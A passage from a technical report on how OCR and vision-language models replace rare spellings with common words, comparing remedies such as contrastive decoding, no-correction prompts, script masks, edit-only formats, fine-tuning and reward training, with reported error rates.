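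### Subtracting the prior

Contrastive decoding is the modern counterpart of subtracting an internal language model. At each output step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the image and once with a degraded image or none, and the decoder subtracts some of the second score from the first. In M3ID, the second run has no image:

score(t) = (1 + w) × log P(t | image, text so far) − w × log P(t | text so far)

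Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) uses the page with random noise added:

score(t) = (1 + α) × log P(t | image, text so far) − α × log P(t | noisy image, text so far)

Unlike the subtraction used in end-to-end speech recognisers, contrastive decoding has no external model to put in place of the prior it removes. It also gives the model's normal score a weight above 1, which changes what the subtraction does. By Bayes' rule, log P(t | image, text so far) is the log of the evidence plus the log of the prior, apart from a constant. If the run without an image gives the same prior, the M3ID score becomes

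score(t) = (1 + w) × log(evidence) + log(prior)

M3ID keeps the prior at full weight and gives the evidence more. The tokens rank in the same order as they would with a language model weight of 1 / (1 + w), so M3ID in effect restores the control over that weight that end-to-end networks had lost. On the phone line, where the recording favours Smyth by 20 to 1 and the prior favours Smith by 100 to 1, setting w to 1 gives 400 to 100 in favour of Smyth. Setting it to 0.5 gives 89 to 100, and the system still writes "Smith". M3ID also has the older remedy's drawback, because setting w to 1 misnames some of the Smiths.

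VCD rests on a slightly different idea. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026), which covers audio versions of both methods, explains that learned biases survive noise but correct perception does not. What the model still predicts from a noisy page should therefore come mostly from its prior. With the usual setting, VCD can choose a token only if the clean image gives it at least a tenth of the top token's probability. This keeps out nonsense, but it also stops VCD from restoring a rare spelling if the model gives it less than a tenth of the common spelling's probability.

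Karamolegkou and colleagues tried both methods on their scans of Ancient Greek and Arabic books, along with two other remedies. The figures are changes in median character error rate, in percentage points, for two sizes of Qwen3-VL, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Method | Greek, 2B | Greek, 8B | Arabic, 2B | Arabic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3ID | −1.06 | −1.73 | +7.76 | +2.91 |
| VCD | +0.25 | +0.13 | −2.95 | −0.50 |
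| Output limited to the script | +74.7 | +62.1 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Text-only correction afterwards | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.87 | +2.38 |

M3ID improved transcription in Greek but worsened it in Arabic. VCD improved it in Arabic but made no reliable difference to the two Qwen models in Greek, and it raised the Greek error rate of a third model, olmOCR, by 1.31 points. M3ID's gains in Greek were also uneven, as the larger Qwen model transcribed 59 pages better with it and 30 worse.

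The gains on Greek may also not hold against ordinary use. Karamolegkou and colleagues barred the model from repeating any three-token sequence, both in the M3ID runs and in the runs they compared them with. This rule can damage a faithful transcript, since real pages contain repeated text.

The study does not explain the reversal between languages. One clue is that the median image gain on correctly read tokens was 0.45 to 1.12 in Greek and 3.88 to 4.43 in Arabic. If the Arabic transcripts already depended heavily on the image, M3ID had less prior to correct for and more chance to amplify misreadings. But Karamolegkou and colleagues warn against comparing these levels across languages, and this explanation doesn't account for why VCD helped in Arabic.

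A more general limit is that subtracting the language prior can introduce more errors than it corrects when most of the output is already right. *Does Location Matter?* (2026) tried this on Qwen2-Audio's judgements about what a recording contains. The subtraction corrected 40.7% of the model's false claims but spoiled 11.1% of its true ones. At those rates, it reduces the total number of errors only when more than about 21% of the claims are false. In a transcript with 5% of its words wrong, it would correct about 2% of all the words and spoil more than 10%. The rates for transcription would surely differ, but the arithmetic is the same as in Ray Smith's simulations. Applying the correction only where the model's confidence was low improved the result. A second model, whose prior was already weak, did not improve.

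### Steering attention to the page

Two other methods leave the model's weights alone and try to strengthen the image's influence inside the network. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, found that models rely less on the image as their output gets longer and end up reciting familiar passages. PAR adds structured noise to the signals that encode each token's position in the sequence, which should make recitation harder. It also detects when the model is overconfident and shifts attention back to the important parts of the image. Yao and colleagues report that this reduced CER by 12%, with the largest benefit on long texts.

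Shu, Lin and colleagues, in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, worked on signs and other text in photographs. In a test they call TextTrap, they changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", and models still read the original words. They then compared the layers of the language model and found that layers which paid more attention to the text in the image were less inclined to produce the wrong word. Their remedy has three steps:

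1. It estimates where the text is from the model's own attention, without a separate text detector.
2. It finds the layer that attends most to that area.
3. It mixes that layer's output into the last layer's, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9, before the model chooses a token.

On a benchmark of 1,740 questions with many numbers, fragments and rare words, the remedy raised the F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL from 48.3 to 53.8 and that of Mini-Monkey from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT, which reads text poorly, gained only 0.6 points. On Mini-Monkey, retraining with misleading questions added 1.0 point, and a prompt that told the model to look at the text regions first added 0.3. The remedy hardly lowered scores on six other benchmarks, but the models still scored far below people, who reached 96.8.

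### Asking for a literal copy

The simplest way to turn the prior down is to say so in the prompt. Lee and colleagues repeated part of their FaithC4 test with a prompt that warned of typos and scrambled words and told the model not to correct anything. They also tried this prompt with the models' reasoning mode switched on. The table gives the word error rates on English pages, adding each model's extra errors on scrambled pages to its rate on clean ones:

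| Model | Prompt | Clean pages | Scrambled pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Ordinary | 0.29% | 2.33% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | No correction | 0.66% | 1.73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | No correction, reasoning mode | 0.29% | 1.50% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Ordinary | 0.25% | 1.73% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No correction | 0.34% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No correction, reasoning mode | 0.44% | 1.51% |

The no-correction prompt cut added errors by 30% to 50% across the three kinds of alteration. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because Lee and colleagues measure added errors relative to each prompt's own error rate on clean pages, and that rate rose with the no-correction prompt. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the total error rate on scrambled pages fell by about a quarter.

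Whether the prompt pays depends on how many pages contain unusual text. If p is their share, Qwen3-VL-4B breaks even when the errors saved on unusual pages equal the errors added on ordinary ones:

p × (2.33 − 1.73) = (1 − p) × (0.66 − 0.29)

This gives a break-even point of p = 0.37 / 0.97, or about 38%. For Qwen3.5-4B it is about 20%. An "unusual" page here has roughly 7% of its words scrambled, which makes it more like an eighteenth-century book than a modern report with a few rare surnames.

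These thresholds are rough. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote no reasoning, yet its clean-page rate went back to 0.29%. If that result holds, the prompt does no harm on clean pages and is worth using everywhere, and the rise to 0.66% may have more to do with the exact form of the prompt than with caution. WER also counts every error equally, so an editor who minds one silently corrected spelling more than two ordinary misreadings would want to use the prompt well below the 38% threshold.

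### Restricting what the model can write

A recogniser with a fixed word list couldn't write anything outside it. The modern equivalent is to restrict which tokens a model can output. Karamolegkou and colleagues used a script mask, which removes, at every step, any token containing characters outside the target alphabet, apart from spaces and permitted punctuation. They also excluded digits so that models wouldn't copy page numbers.

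In Greek, the mask raised the median CER of all five VLMs, by 12.0 to 74.7 points. The mask can only select from the tokens already in a model's vocabulary, and only 769 of Qwen3-VL-2B's tokens passed the Greek mask, against 4,197 for Arabic. A model that normally writes Greek with other tokens then has to spell with those that remain, much as Hetherington's recogniser had to build "Indianapolis" out of short words in its vocabulary. The number of tokens doesn't fully explain the errors, however. DeepSeek-OCR kept 862 tokens in Greek and had the smallest increase there, but it kept 3,426 in Arabic, where its median CER rose by 79.2 points.

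For the other four models, the Arabic mask changed little because at most 2.7% of any model's Arabic lines contained stray Latin letters. A mask also can't prevent a prior override, since the common word is in the same alphabet as the rare word it replaces.

Restricting a corrector is more promising, because an unrestricted one can rewrite everything. Karamolegkou and colleagues gave each transcript to Qwen3-VL-8B with three worked examples but no image. In Greek, correction improved four of the seven systems. Tesseract improved most, with its median CER falling by 0.90 points. In Arabic, correction made six of the seven worse. Kraken, the most accurate Arabic system at 3.1%, worsened most, by 4.50 points. The corrector improved 185 of Kraken's lines and made 2,298 worse.

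An edit-only format limits this kind of damage. With edit tags, the model labels each word "keep", "delete" or "replace with …", and a program applies the labels. With search-and-replace edits, the model writes a passage to find and its replacement. In both formats the program copies everything else from the source, so the model can't change it by accident.

In the earlier example, a model that copied 99.99% of tokens correctly had an even chance of reproducing a whole document without error. If it instead makes ten edits with 30 new tokens each, it writes only 300 tokens into the document and has a 97% chance of getting them all right. Mistakes in the search passage are mostly harmless. If the model writes "Michaela" where the source has "Michaella", the search finds nothing, and the program can report the failure instead of changing the name. The program should also reject a search passage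 that occurs more than once, because an edit meant for one Smyth could be applied to another.

An edit-only format protects only the text outside the edits. A model can still propose a needless change, or normalise a name while replacing a sentence for a good reason. The program must also enforce the format, because the GPT models in Laban and colleagues' tests often rewrote whole files even when they had editing tools. The format doesn't help with a first transcription, because there is no text yet to protect.

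### Training on the collection and for literal output

Earlier speech recognisers could improve greatly with a little material from a new domain. Small VLMs can also improve greatly with a little material in Lakota, a Native American language with about 2,000 speakers and more than ten spelling systems.

Wright, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR*, transcribed 44 pages by hand. Thirty came from typescripts that the Lakota linguist Ella Deloria made in the 1930s, with the accents and other marks added in pen. Without training, the best open model, GLM-OCR, had a character error rate of 17.1%, mostly because it left out these marks. The team fine-tuned it on about 35 pages and tested it on others, rotating the pages so that each served as a test page once. They compared direct transcription with correcting a first draft, with and without the image:

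| Method | CER |
|---|---|
| GLM-OCR, no training | 17.1% |
| Text-only correction, three models | 10.6% to 15.5% |
| Fine-tuned to transcribe | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuned to correct a draft with the image | 3.9% |

Training on nine pages gave nearly the same result as training on 35, and four pages were enough to bring the rate below 10%. Text-only correction needed 18 pages before it improved on the untrained model. This makes sense if the main fault is missing marks, because the marks are on the page but not in the draft that text-only correction works from.

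The 3.9% error rate depends on people having marked every line of text by hand. When a program found the lines, both fine-tuned models had error rates of about 7%, which is the realistic figure for most archives. Part of the increase came from the program cutting off some of the marks above the letters. Reading whole pages at once gave an error rate of about 12%.

Fine-tuning on a collection changes a model's prior as well as how it reads letters, so a model trained on one spelling system might impose it on another. There was no sign of this in direct transcription of Lakota, where training on both spelling systems together gave error rates of 5.4% and 3.5%, against 5.4% and 3.8% for models trained on one system each. The correction models did worse when trained on both, with error rates of 5.7% and 5.2% against 5.1% and 3.6%.

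An archive without transcribed pages can use a model that someone has trained for fidelity in general. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, trained two-billion-parameter Qwen models on 14,400 documents, two-fifths of them with altered words. Their method, GAD-RL, works like this:

1. The model writes several transcripts of the same page.
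2. A program gives each one a reward for its similarity to the true text. On altered pages, the reward also depends on the share of altered words that the transcript reproduces exactly.
3. Training makes the transcripts with above-average rewards more likely.
4. If none of the transcripts is good enough, the rewards give little guidance. A second model, the teacher, which has seen the correct text, then shows the first which token should come next. This help fades as the transcripts improve and stops once one of them scores 0.95.

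The separate reward for altered words serves the same purpose as a separate error rate for names. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-2B on CHAOS-Bench, 500 pages from academic papers with corrupted characters, and on GlitchText, a collection of altered familiar passages that Yao and colleagues had built:

| Training | Altered words copied exactly, CHAOS-Bench | Altered text corrected, GlitchText | General document score |
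|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 14.9% | 80.1 |
| Examples of correct transcripts | 37.6% | 10.7% | 90.3 |
| Rewards | 51.5% | 4.2% | 90.8 |
| Rewards and teacher (GAD-RL) | 59.9% | 3.4% | 91.2 |

The general score rose as well, so the gain in fidelity did not make ordinary reading worse. Training with rewards worked better than training on examples, as it did when Zhu and colleagues trained a model to repair code without rewriting it. But even the best version missed two altered words in five. On a separate set of 1,000 synthetic pages, the reward-trained model's score rose from 7% to 98% during training, while on CHAOS-Bench it ended at about 51%. The model evidently learned to copy the kinds of alteration it had practised on far better than alterations in general, and natural misspellings and rare surnames are yet another kind.

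*HisDoc-OCR* trains a model to transcribe old Chinese books, giving extra weight to each character's first appearance on a page. The model can guess later appearances from what it has already written, but it has to read the first one from the image.

### Checking against a second reader

Older recognisers used filler models to mark words outside their vocabulary. Foundation models need another way to flag uncertain words, and their own confidence is a poor guide. Whisper computes three warning signs as it transcribes: the average probability of its output, how repetitive the text is, and the probability that nobody is speaking. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a classifier on these three values to detect invented text and reached an F1 score of only 23.6%. Prior overrides should be even harder to detect this way, because a strong prior produces high confidence. In the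 "two of thew" example, the odds of 35 to 1 for "the" mean that the model is 97% confident when it changes a word the writer intended.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried abstention, discarding any transcript that was much too long. This did not improve any system's median CER in either language. The rule targets endless repetition, which is rare, and doesn't catch fluent wrong words. It also compares the transcript's length with that of the correct text, which an archive wouldn't have.

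A more promising way to find doubtful words is to have a program compare a VLM's transcript with a traditional recogniser's and flag the differences. Only 13 of the 17,232 words in the Greek scans were misread by all seven systems, so nearly every word was read correctly by at least one. In Arabic the figure was 946 of 32,892. The VLMs' mistakes also most need this check, since 44.5% of their misread Arabic words came out as real words, against 21.9% of Kraken's.

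Flagging every word on which DocTR and Qwen disagree would give the reviewer too many flags. Judging by their error rates, the two disagree on about a fifth of the words or more on the median Uruguayan page. Checking only names would be manageable, since a 500-word page with ten names might produce about three flags. The program could reduce these further by ignoring differences of one or two letters, because DocTR's errors are usually that small. It would still catch one person's name in place of another's, but it would miss "Michaela" for "Michaella".

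A traditional recogniser can also read the text and pass it to a language model to interpret. In Lee and colleagues' product-code test, this combination had a median F1 score of 93.5%, against 68.6% for VLMs that worked directly from the images, though Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.8% on its own. Across 12 systems, those that lost the most accuracy on random letters in FaithC4 also tended to find the fewest codes (a rank correlation of −0.76). Testing a model on altered text can therefore help an archive decide whether to adopt it.

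A person has to settle the doubtful names, and people miss plausible errors when they read straight through a transcript. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) describes a more focused review for abbreviated Latin court records. A handwriting recogniser makes the first draft, and a language model then lists each ambiguous name with alternative readings and confidence scores for an expert to check. But the same step also regularises the names, which could remove the spelling the expert needs to see. It would be safer to leave the draft unchanged and put the suggestions beside it, with the image of the name. A suggestion would then enter the text only if the expert accepted it after comparing it with the page.

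| Remedy | Original use | Modern form | Test result | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply expected words | Contact lists, word classes | Glossary in the prompt | Errors on listed phrases 29% → 23%, overall WER unchanged | Short list, clear audio, model trained to use lists |
| Subtract the prior | Internal language model subtraction | M3ID, VCD | M3ID improved Greek and harmed Arabic; VCD helped only in Arabic | Trial on the same script and model |
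| Weaken the prior | Language model weight | No-correction prompt | 30–50% fewer added errors, sometimes more on clean pages | Many unusual forms, or no clean-page cost |
| Restrict the output | Fixed word list | Script mask | CER up 12 to 75 points in Greek | Tokens that can spell the text |
| Protect existing words | Smith's dictionary rule | Edit tags, search-and-replace | GPT models with editing tools still rewrote whole files | Program that enforces small edits |
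| Adapt to the material | Book vocabulary, local recordings | Fine-tuning on the collection | Lakota CER 17.1% → 3.9%, or 7% with automatic line-finding | A few transcribed pages |
| Train for the desired result | Weights tuned for fewest errors | Reward for literal output | Altered words copied 4% → 60% | Practice text like the real material |
| Mark doubtful words | Filler models | Second recogniser, review of names | All seven systems misread only 13 of 17,232 Greek words | Readers that err differently, and a person with the page |
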